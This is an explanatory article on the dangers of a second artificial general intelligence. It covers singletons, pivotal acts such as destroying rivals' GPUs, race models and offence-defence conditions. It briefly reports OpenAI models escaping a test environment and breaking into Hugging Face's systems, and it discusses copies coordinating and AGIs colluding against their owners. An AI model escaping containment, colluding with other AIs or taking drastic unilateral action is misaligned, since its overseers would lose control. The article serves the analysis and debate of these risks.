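# The danger of a second artificial general intelligence

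## What is meant by a second AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Much of the writing on its dangers is about whether the developer of the first such system can make it do what people intend, and what happens if the developer fails. A smaller and more scattered literature covers what changes when there is a second. Some contributors think a second AGI would be the greater danger, while others think it would be the best safeguard against the first.

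Suppose a careful developer builds an AGI, tests it at length and finds that it obeys. Some months later, a less careful developer who skipped most of the tests builds a second AGI, which does not reliably obey. The first developer has given the world a trustworthy system and shown that people can build one, but this does not by itself make the second system safer. If one uncontrolled AGI is enough to cause a catastrophe, the first developer's care only delayed it by some months, unless somebody made use of that time. If the obedient AGI can detect and restrain the disobedient one, that care may have achieved much more.

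Definitions of AGI vary slightly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the bar at the level of the most competent humans. A **superintelligence** is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks; the paper suggests it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. AGI could lead to superintelligence through an **intelligence explosion**, which is rapid, self-reinforcing progress once AI does the work of improving AI, including its software, its chips and the means of producing them. The paper allows that superintelligence might instead develop slowly, and it cites philosophers who doubt the idea of an intelligence explosion. The speed of progress determines how much a delay of a few months matters. A developer who is months behind will have a somewhat worse product if progress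 is slow, but may face a superintelligence if an explosion begins in the interval.

Training an AI model produces its **weights**, a very large set of numbers. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model, and each running copy is an **instance**. An AGI is **aligned** if it pursues what its developers or users intend, and **misaligned** if it pursues something else. An AGI aligned with a tyrant would pursue the tyrant's aims, so the second developer in the case above could do great harm even with a perfectly aligned AGI.

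### Four kinds of second AGI

The most familiar kind of second AGI is a rival's system, as in the opening case. Another developer trains it independently, so it has its own weights, its own owner and whatever goals its training produced. What the first developer learned about its own system may not hold for this one. The two systems also have no ready channel between them, and would have to establish one across company or national boundaries before they could coordinate.

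A stolen or leaked copy has the same weights as the original, so at the moment of the theft it has exactly the dispositions that the first developer gave it. A copy trained to follow whoever operates it will follow the thief, and if the copy was trained to refuse certain requests, the thief can train it further until it complies. Theft also spares the thief the labour and cost of training a model, which is why some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite believe that espionage could make any national advantage in AI short-lived. The copy and the original run on separate networks, but their identical weights should make each unusually good at predicting the other, which may help them coordinate.

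Further instances of the same model share its weights and owner, so for some purposes they are simply more of the first AGI. A developer who uses a second instance to check the first, for example, gets a check with little independence, because both instances share any flaw in the weights. But instances can receive different instructions, hold different information and act in different places. They can also become very numerous, and Rendall and colleagues note that AIs able to copy themselves could come to outnumber people. Instances can also coordinate easily. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, describes many agents coordinating in real time during that episode. Kaplan, the computer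 scientist he was interviewing, was not alarmed and attributed the fear of extinction by AI mainly to films and science fiction.

The second AGI may be a successor to the first, with the same owner but new weights. Its developer must then achieve alignment again, and success with the predecessor is only indirect evidence of success with the new model. OpenAI's recent models illustrate this. The company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Within weeks, safety concerns led it to abandon the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. By early December, the blogger thezvi was describing GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model in *AI #197*. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, GPT-6 Astra was the first model it trained with other models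 in a significant supervising role. An earlier AI can thus help form the goals of a later one, for better or worse, which gives the two a means of coordination that a rival's system lacks.

### Singleton and multipolar outcomes

The vocabulary for describing how several AGIs would affect the global distribution of power comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a **singleton** as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify, as would a friendly superintelligence that nobody else was strong enough to thwart.

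According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems. His first example is the arms race, which is costly even when it doesn't lead to war. He also notes an obvious drawback: "All the eggs are in one basket." When one state among many goes bad, its neighbours may overtake it, intervene in it, take in its emigrants or give its people a better example to follow. None of these remedies exists under a bad singleton, which might last indefinitely with good enough surveillance. Much of the later argument over a second AGI repeats these points, with those who fear a second AGI emphasizing the arms race and those who welcome it emphasizing the danger of a bad singleton.

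Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, and AI was one of the routes he described. A developer's lead is the time between its reaching a level of capability and the next developer's reaching it. He argued that an agency with a decisive lead could use its technological superiority to keep others from catching up. Enough superiority to dominate every rival in this way is now called a **decisive strategic advantage**. In the opening case, the careful developer's lead of a few months might therefore be enough to ensure that a second AGI never appears. That would be no comfort if the first one were misaligned. *Singleton*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, points out that a singleton might destroy civilisation on coming to power.

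In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom contrasted the singleton with the **multipolar** outcome, which the Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* describes as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world. The terms refer to the number of decision-makers rather than machines, so one AGI does not necessarily mean a singleton, nor two a multipolar world. A million instances under one owner are compatible with a singleton, and Bostrom even allowed that many separate agents who came to hold the same values would together amount to one. Conversely, if the owner of the only AGI on Earth still has to reckon with other people's armies, the world remains multipolar.

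### Whether there is a first

People who speak of a first and a second AGI assume that there is a threshold for AGI and that a system crosses it on a particular day. The events of September 2026 suggest that there may be no such day.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra fitted the definition. Within days Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Huang has an interest in the claim, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, an association of researchers, points out that neither man named a definition or a test,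 and that no generally accepted test exists.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that the company made no formal claim in its launch materials that Astra meets this standard. *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), from the blog Tech Trenches, points out that the company also left out Astra's score on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. The omission alone proves little. But Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below its predecessor when the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran its own version of GDPval, which weakens the case for calling Astra an AGI on economic grounds.

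The best evidence for the claim comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that defines AGI differently, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 test puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions; humans can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. With the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. The same model's score on the same test therefore varied by 37 points depending on how much it could carry forward. The test environments are also closed and rule-bound, unlike the real world. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president,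 considered the results real progress towards generalisation but wrote, as quoted by Live Science, "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

Other definitions of AGI lead to different conclusions about Astra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage once proposed ten varied tasks and held that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus thought Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada de la AGI* (2026). Huang had already announced AGI in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. His standard then was an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026).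 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the launch, as the Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* notes. OpenAI had already dropped AGI as the condition for ending its payments to Microsoft. Since April 2026, Tech Trenches reports, those payments run through 2030 regardless of technological progress.

*GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, sets out four incompatible definitions of AGI, which stress economic value, learning efficiency, the profile of cognitive abilities and the acceleration of research. It concludes that AGI has not arrived, because its arrival would have ended the dispute over definitions. That follows only if the threshold is sharp. Adults exist even though nobody can name the day on which a child became an adult in judgement. If generality comes gradually and unevenly, people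 will go on disagreeing about whether AGI has arrived long after the systems have changed the world.

Later claims have widened the disagreement. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 problem about prime numbers, produced with Anthropic's model Claude. Two days later Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived. He named no model and offered no specific evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that this superintelligence still could not learn to drive in 20 hours as a 17-year-old does, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026)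 took the middle position that a threshold "has clearly been crossed", although human researchers still set the agenda. Within about a week of Musk's post, Shane Legg, the Google DeepMind co-founder who helped to give AGI its name, still placed AGI in the future, raising his probability of it by 2028 from 50% to 65%, Inc. Russia reports.

According to Tom's Hardware, Artificial Analysis's general index put Astra about level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, while Live Science reports that Astra trailed both that model and one from Meta. Anyone who grants that Astra is an AGI can hardly deny that its competitors are too, in which case a second AGI already exists and may even have preceded Astra. The AGI Society notes that OpenAI also had a more capable internal model at the time. Marcus, by contrast, thinks no AGI exists yet.

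This confusion doesn't undermine the arguments about a second AGI, because each depends on a particular capability rather than on the label. The capability might be doing AI research without people, breaking into well-defended networks, or winning a war. A system may be the first to gain one of these capabilities and the third to gain another. Each argument requires a second system with the relevant capability, and an account of what the first system to gain it could have done in the meantime.

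Writers hold six main views about the danger of a second AGI. Some argue that a safe first AGI protects nobody from an unsafe second one unless its owner uses it for a pivotal act, an action that durably prevents others from building a catastrophic AGI. Others think the harm comes earlier, because a developer who fears a rival's AGI will hurry and so make its own unsafe. Strategists worry that two AGIs could fight, or that the prospect of a rival's AGI could provoke their owners to war. Others fear instead that AGIs could collude against the people they ought to serve. Some argue that even if every AGI obeys its owner, competition among the owners could still displace people from the economy and from power. Others disagree with all of these views and see a second AGI as a protection, because when there are several AGIs, the others can restrain any one that goes wrong.

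## The view that a safe first AGI does not protect against an unsafe second

The best-known statement of this view is *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spends most of the list on the difficulty of aligning a powerful system. But several early items concern a danger that would remain even if one developer succeeded, because the others would keep working on AGI.

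Yudkowsky first argues that the ability to build AGI will spread. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving the algorithms and publishing the improvements, so building an AGI takes a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power. He supposes that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others can too. If all the powerful developers agree not to build an AGI, they only delay the day a weaker one does. He thinks only a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software would remove the deadline.

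A cautious developer might respond by building an AGI too weak to hurt anybody. Yudkowsky grants that such an AGI is as safe as a sponge, but says it would not stop a careless rival, for which his stock example is Facebook AI Research, from destroying the world six months later. Stopping the rival takes what he calls a **pivotal act**, a single large task, done with an AGI while few or no others exist, that "prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world". His usual example is burning all the GPUs in the world with microscopic machines. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it as a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act requires. He avoids naming a real candidate because every one he knows of is well outside respectable political opinion.

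The last step in Yudkowsky's argument is his claim that "There are no pivotal weak acts." If people could prevent all further AGIs with the abilities they already have, they could do so today. They can't, because they face opponents of roughly equal ability who don't want to be stopped. So a pivotal act needs an AI that can do things its owners could not have worked out themselves, and such an AI is safe only if its alignment holds. He compares it to a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as its operators actively maintain the properties that prevent a meltdown. The developer also can't train the AI on a thousand failed attempts at an act like burning all GPUs, because people would notice the first one. The alignment therefore has to hold in conditions that training never covered.

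According to this argument, a safe first AGI is either too weak to stop the second or so powerful that making it safe is the whole problem. Yudkowsky's standard for alignment is low. He would accept an AGI that performed the pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks the alternative is almost certain death for everyone.

The figure of five rivals in two years is a guess, and the length of a leader's head start is in dispute. The claim about weak acts, which is more interesting to test, rests partly on a failed search and partly on the assumption that anything people cannot do now requires abilities beyond theirs. But some tasks are impossible now only because there are too few people to do them. Inspecting every data centre on Earth every day is one example, since inspection itself is not hard to understand. A million instances of an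 obedient AGI no cleverer than a good engineer might manage it, if governments let them in. Yudkowsky could answer that a million such instances inside the world's data centres would not be harmless either. That seems right, but their developer could at least test them on the work they would later do, which he says the developer of a GPU-burner cannot do.

### Local and global solutions

*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) made much the same point three years earlier, in calmer terms. A **local solution** makes one particular AI safe. Alignment and "boxing" (confining an AI to a closed environment) are both local solutions. A **global solution** ensures that no AI on Earth is dangerous. The paper notes that most proposals in the field are local, and that a local solution cannot by itself determine the course of history,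 because other AIs may appear that lack it.

A local solution becomes global only if something extends it to all other AIs. Turchin and colleagues suggest that an international agreement could do this, or that the first AI could do it by becoming a singleton, the sole power in the world. They sort global solutions by how many AIs each would leave. A ban would leave none, a second group of solutions would leave one AI that prevents all others, and a third would leave many that police each other. In a fourth group, humans might themselves become part of the AI. Yudkowsky's pivotal act is one way to reach either of the first two outcomes.

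Turchin and colleagues also consider having the careful developer give its method away, or sell alignment as a product with customer support. They think other developers would have good reason to buy it, since nobody wants to lose control of their own AI. But the method has to reach every developer that matters, and a buyer could use it to align an AI with what Turchin and colleagues call a "dangerous, egoistic goal".

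A free method may also find no takers if following it is expensive. Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, worries about a world where a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. She gives four conditions that would make this likely:

- Safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI.
- Progress depends on better software more than on more computing power.
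- The computing power available to individuals grows quickly, and unsafe AGI is the more straightforward extension of existing techniques.
- Organisations cannot keep software secret for long, because their security is poor or because somebody is willing to go as far as extortion to get it.

She adds a related case in which a safe AGI comes first but has too little defensive advantage to protect anyone from the unsafe ones that soon follow.

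Bergal was extrapolating from the machine learning of 2020, when small teams could reproduce a large laboratory's results with far fewer resources. The condition about computing power has since looked doubtful at the frontier, because training a leading model takes far more processors than a small team could afford. This barrier helps only until the weights leak or the same capability becomes cheap, so Bergal's fourth condition matters more than it did.

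### Risk across many developers

Simple arithmetic supports this view. If each of *n* developers independently has a probability *p* of building a catastrophic AGI, and one such AGI is enough to cause a catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 5%, that probability is 40% with ten developers and 64% with twenty. If safety research halves each developer's risk to 2.5% while the number of developers doubles from ten to twenty, the probability is still 40%.

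The weak assumption is that developers succeed or fail independently. They hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and use similar methods, so they may well succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 5% chance that the standard method of alignment fails for everybody, and otherwise it works for everybody. Each developer's risk is still 5%, but the total risk is also 5%, however many developers there are. In a more plausible, intermediate case, there is a 10% chance that alignment is hard, in which case each developer has a 41% risk, and a 90% chance that it is easy, in which case each has a 1% risk. The average is again 5% per developer. The table compares the three cases.

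| Number of developers | Independent risks | Partly shared risks | Wholly shared risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% | 5% |

So shared causes of failure greatly reduce the danger that additional developers bring. They also mean that the first AGI's safety is evidence about the second's. In the middle case, if the first system is safe, alignment is probably easy, and the second developer's risk falls from 5% to about 3.5%. In the extreme case, the second AGI is a stolen copy of the first. It starts with exactly the original's flaws, so any added danger comes from what the thief does with it.

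Other considerations raise the total again. The formula gives every developer the same 5% risk, but latecomers may be more careless than the leader. Turchin and colleagues recall that Manhattan Project scientists wrote a report on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, while the Soviet Union later exploded a bomb over its own troops. If nine developers have a 5% risk and the tenth has a 50% risk, all independent, the total is 68%, and making the nine safer cannot bring it below 50%. Turchin and colleagues estimated that there were about a hundred AI teams in 2019, give or take a factor of ten, though they thought about ten large companies did most of the research.

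The same figures can be used to judge how much risk is acceptable in a pivotal act. Suppose the first of ten AGIs has turned out safe. If the risks are independent, the other nine still carry a 37% chance of catastrophe, so a pivotal act with a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe would be less risky. In the middle case the other nine carry only a 14% chance, and the same act would increase the risk. Yudkowsky can accept a fifty-fifty gamble because he puts the danger from each further developer close to certainty. Someone who thinks alignment is moderately likely to succeed, and likely to succeed for most developers if it does for one, should accept only a much safer act or none. These calculations leave out what the winner does with its power afterwards. They also assume that no AGI could restrain another, and a catastrophic system would matter less if the safe ones could contain it.

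### When every AGI obeys

If everyone could align their AGIs perfectly, *p* in the calculation above would be zero, but only for AGIs that nobody intended to be catastrophic. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) thinks the danger lies in the power that superintelligence will confer and in how much easier it will make dangerous technologies to develop, and that people are wrong to look for it in an AI escaping control. He complains that much alignment work brings that power sooner without making the world less vulnerable to it.

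In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), the alignment researcher Seth Herd describes how things could go wrong even if alignment is solved. He expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders rather than some ideal of human values, because the people in charge of AGI projects like power, and because obedience is probably easier to build. If progress is fairly slow, these AGIs will not have tiny robots that can melt GPUs. To stop other AGIs, an owner would have to hack and sabotage rival projects and then monitor the world for new ones. The owner may lack the nerve to try, and the attempt might fail or escalate into nuclear war.

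AGIs that can improve themselves therefore spread to more and more owners. Herd argues that one owner will eventually order an AGI to hide, build self-replicating factories, grow more intelligent and develop new weapons until it can win. Better network security doesn't help against an attacker who works underground or, if necessary, away from Earth. The first owner to attack probably wins. The result could be extinction, or permanent tyranny if a vicious owner strikes while better people are hoping for peace.

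Herd likens this to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the others, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody betrayed anyone. Players can punish a betrayal when the game repeats, but here the victor leaves nobody able to retaliate. The comparison is weaker for owners who would rather live in peace than rule the world, since they gain nothing by attacking peaceful neighbours and attack only out of fear that somebody else will attack first. But one vicious owner is enough to justify that fear, so the formula of the previous section applies again, with *p* as the chance that an owner is vicious. The assumption of independence is easier to believe here, because owners do not get their characters from a common training method.

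One reader objected in the comments that Herd's claim that a pivotal act would be difficult conflicts with his claim that the first to attack probably wins. The reader argued that, to win for good, an attack must stop anyone from building a new AGI and displacing the winner, which would make it a pivotal act. So either a pivotal act is feasible or attacking first does not secure victory.

In his reply, Herd accepts that the same capabilities serve for both, but answers that an act can be possible and still be risky and bloody. Decent owners will put it off, perhaps until it has become bloodier still, so the worst owner is likely to move first. This saves the scenario, but it now requires a period in which an attack can succeed if the attacker accepts mass destruction, while no attack is yet clean enough for a decent owner to accept. Such a period is plausible, because an owner who will accept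 any amount of damage always has more options than one who won't. Nobody knows how long it would last, and if it were short, the decent owners might survive it.

After the discussion he also revised his forecast, and now thought the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, before self-improving AGI spread, because the alternative would look so bad to them. He hopes they will declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits widely enough to bring other governments along, and enforce it with as little force as possible. He thinks a handful of superintelligences under a few governments might coexist for a while, but not indefinitely. Nuclear deterrence has lasted so far, but among only nine countries.

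Another commenter doubted that anyone would carry out a pivotal act. Such an act is illegal, AI companies mostly obey the law, and none has shown signs of planning one. Governments are more likely to attempt one, but the United States did not attack the Soviet atomic project before it produced a bomb, even though a successful attack might have preserved the American monopoly. The precedent is a good one because the American government had both the motive and a temporary advantage. It suggests that a leader may see the case for pre-emption and still decide against it.

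### Conditions for a pre-emptive act

Herd's scenario depends on attack being easier than defence, which he mostly assumes. Eli Tyre, in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, tries to state exactly what has to be true before the leader must strike first. For any avenue of attack *x*, such as cyberwar or engineered microscopic machines, he considers four properties:

- *O(x)*: offence is easier than defence.
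- *I(x)*: a small advantage in intelligence outweighs a large disadvantage in material resources.
- *C(x)*: an attacker can develop and use the weapon cheaply.
- *Q(x)*: an attacker can develop and use it quietly.

In logical notation, a pre-emptive pivotal act is needed if

∃*x* [ (*O(x)* ∨ *I(x)*) ∧ (*C(x)* ∨ *Q(x)*) ]

or in words, if there is at least one avenue on which either offence or intelligence has the upper hand, and which is also either cheap or quiet.

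To explain how intelligence trades off against resources, Tyre imagines a battle between two fleets of drones, each controlled by an AI, and asks how many extra drones one AI would need to match an opponent that is 50% smarter. If it would need only a few, humans could use their large existing stock of resources to hold off a smarter system for some time. But if no realistic number would be enough, even a slightly smarter rival would be deadly.

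Nuclear weapons show why the second half of the formula matters. Offence dominates, since the threat of retaliation is almost the only defence against a nuclear missile. But the weapons need scarce uranium and a complicated industry, which makes them expensive and hard to hide, so other countries have been able to limit their spread. Tyre points out that if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with household materials, no treaty would have held. Yudkowsky's microscopic machines would meet all four conditions, as he imagines an attacker making them for a few hundred dollars.

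Tyre thinks the formula is probably true, mainly because of its "there is at least one" clause. A defender has to hold every avenue an attacker might choose. Even if defenders can do that today, new technology keeps opening other avenues, and he expects new ones within months once AIs are doing the science. He thinks a state or a coalition of states could carry out the pivotal act instead of a company. If the formula is false, friendly AIs could build defences that hold, but only if the strongest system is not too far ahead of the rest and the AIs don't collude.

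A reader of Tyre's essay objected that few weapons in history have favoured offence so decisively. Russia had many ways to attack Ukraine and still failed to conquer it. German submarines had the advantage over Allied shipping for part of the First World War, but Germany lost the war. Tyre says he is unsure how to respond. He suggests that most aggressors want to take what their victims have rather than annihilate them, and that Russia could destroy Ukraine with nuclear weapons if that were its aim. He adds that one-sided wars may be poorly remembered because they end too quickly or never begin.

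The submarine example seems to reveal a missing condition, which is that winning on the front where the attacker has the advantage must also win the war, or at least yield resources that the attacker can use to win elsewhere. Tyre believes that a cleverer AI could convert its gains, for instance by making money on the stock market and buying robots, but he concedes that this might take months or years. A slow conversion gives others time to notice, which weakens the case for striking before a rival AGI exists. One of his commenters proposed acting slightly later, once it is clear whether the new AGI is hostile but before it has gathered the means to do much harm. A leader who chose this course would need excellent surveillance, but would not have to attack all other laboratories on suspicion.

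### Critch's objection to planning a pivotal act

The AI researcher Andrew Critch opposes plans to perform a pivotal act because he thinks they do serious harm long before anybody carries them out. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022), he asks how other laboratories would react to one that intended to burn their GPUs. They would fear that it might destroy the world by mistake, and would become desperate to "get there first" with a pivotal act of their own. The plan would thus increase the haste and carelessness that were supposed to justify it. The laboratory would also need staff willing to break property laws and cross state borders for the greater good. Its chief executive would have to worry that one of them might steal an AGI on a thumb drive and use it against the company for some other greater good.

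Turchin and colleagues had raised a similar worry about states. If an American AI had to prevent the creation of a Chinese one, this could count as an act of war, and China might strike first to stop the Americans from building their AI. Even a public proposal to give the first AI this task could attract the attention of secret services, and would discourage researchers from sharing any safety theory that depended on it.

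Critch accepts that humanity needs a large change of course, and he agrees with Yudkowsky that there are no pivotal weak acts. But he draws the opposite conclusion, that no single actor should attempt anything so dangerous. He prefers a **pivotal process**, in which many institutions bring about the same outcome piece by piece. His example is an "AI immune system", which would combine a far more secure internet with a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. One company might design the devices and several states install them, each on its own territory. Critch claims that this would be safer and more practical than one laboratory acting alone, but he does not predict that it would succeed.

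Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the alternative sounds gentler only because Critch leaves it vague. Someone, he wrote, has to run the pulse emitters, monitor every computer in the world, and deal with countries that refuse. He asked what violence Critch had in mind against those countries, and whether the resulting authority would stay friendly to its citizens. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are. Another commenter doubted that the system would work, because a rogue AI could probably hack any program complex enough to recognise it.

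These replies show that a pivotal process might need as much force as a pivotal act. They do not answer Critch's point about fear, because people react differently to force when they have had a say in it. A state that helps to install the emitters has less reason to panic than one that discovers a foreign company's plan to destroy its computers. The stronger reply is that the process may never happen. Many governments would have to agree on a danger that most of them have not yet seen. When Critch was writing, they had not even jointly banned laboratory work that makes viruses more dangerous, and that danger is much easier to grasp. If the process fails and nobody has prepared an alternative, the safe first AGI does not protect against an unsafe second.

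It is also uncertain how much a developer can reassure its rivals by not planning a pivotal act. The argument for such an act is public, and any competitor can work out that whoever builds AGI first will have a motive to stop the rest. A leader's promise to leave its rivals alone is easy to make, and those who doubt it have much the same reason to hurry as if the leader had openly threatened them.

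## The view that fear of a second AGI makes the first unsafe

Rushing because a second AGI is expected can cause a disaster before that AGI exists. A developer who expects a rival to finish soon may skip tests that would have revealed a flaw in its own system, and the rival may do the same for the same reason. The catastrophe then comes from whichever AGI is finished first.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this idea into a small mathematical model that economists and political scientists are still revising. Several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 −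 *s*. No other team gets to finish, so only the winner's precautions affect the outcome.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its **enmity** towards the rival. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It then wins, and its expected payoff is about *s* − *d*. If it accepts defeat, the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, which gives the laggard an expected payoff of (1 − *e*)*s*. So the laggard stays behind as long as

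*s* − *d* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the laggard a reason to overtake. It therefore chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or complete safety if *d*/*e* is more than 1.

The lead is measured on the same scale as safety, so the laggard could close a lead of 0.2 by giving up a fifth of full precautions. At *e* = 1, a lead of 0.2 means an 80% risk of disaster, and a lead of 0.6 means a 40% risk. At *e* = 0.2, a lead of 0.2 means no risk. In the 80% case, the leader takes that risk to stay ahead of a team that has cut its precautions to zero and still never builds an AGI.

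### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also let each team draw its capability at random from between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is large, capability matters more than corner-cutting, and the risk falls. They compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to the case where *μ* is 2.

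| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Only one team ever builds an AGI here, but extra teams still add a great deal of risk because a crowded field makes that team less careful. The average gap between the best and second-best teams is 0.67 with two teams and only 0.33 with five. In the previous section's arithmetic, extra teams added risk because each one might build a catastrophic AGI.

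Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that knowledge about capabilities increased the risk. A leader who knows that the runner-up is close will cut its precautions, while a leader who knows nothing has less reason to. But if enmity is low and skill counts for little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. And if teams know only their own capability and skill counts for a lot, additional teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut their precautions and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

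The model leaves out much that could matter. The teams choose once and cannot react to each other afterwards, the team with the best score always wins, and teams are given their leads and cannot lengthen them by working harder. Later models relax these assumptions, and some of the results change.

### Luck, observation and a second chance at disaster

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the original model. A state whose score is ahead by *g* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mg*)), where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, and 88% if *m* is 10. In the limit as *m* grows, the state with the highest score always wins, as in the original model. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners then makes victory more certain.

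Luck also changes the result about information. A state that learns its rival's capability may find that the two states are far apart and relax, or find that they are close and abandon its precautions. Unless *m* is high, the first effect is stronger, so it is safer for states to know each other's capability than to know only their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the Manhattan Project, where uncertainty about German progress helped put speed ahead of safety. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

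In the original model, the loser can do no harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's precautions affect the risk of disaster, as they would if a second AGI followed the first. The more the loser's safety matters relative to the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions while everyone shares the benefit, so each takes too few. The danger described in the previous section therefore makes this one worse, because a developer has less reason to be careful if a careless rival may cause a disaster anyway.

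A laggard need not be reckless, however. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding whether to use a technology before they have learned to make it safe. It finds that if the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the same work finds that a wide gap between the states raises the risk when hostility is high and lowers it when hostility is low, whereas in the original model a wider gap is always safer.

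The number of competitors still matters when the competitors are companies with budgets. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical number of companies, they race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies also moves money from safety to speed in their model, so mergers can sometimes help. Armstrong and colleagues also advised encouraging teams to merge, which they thought was the most useful way to reduce the number of teams.

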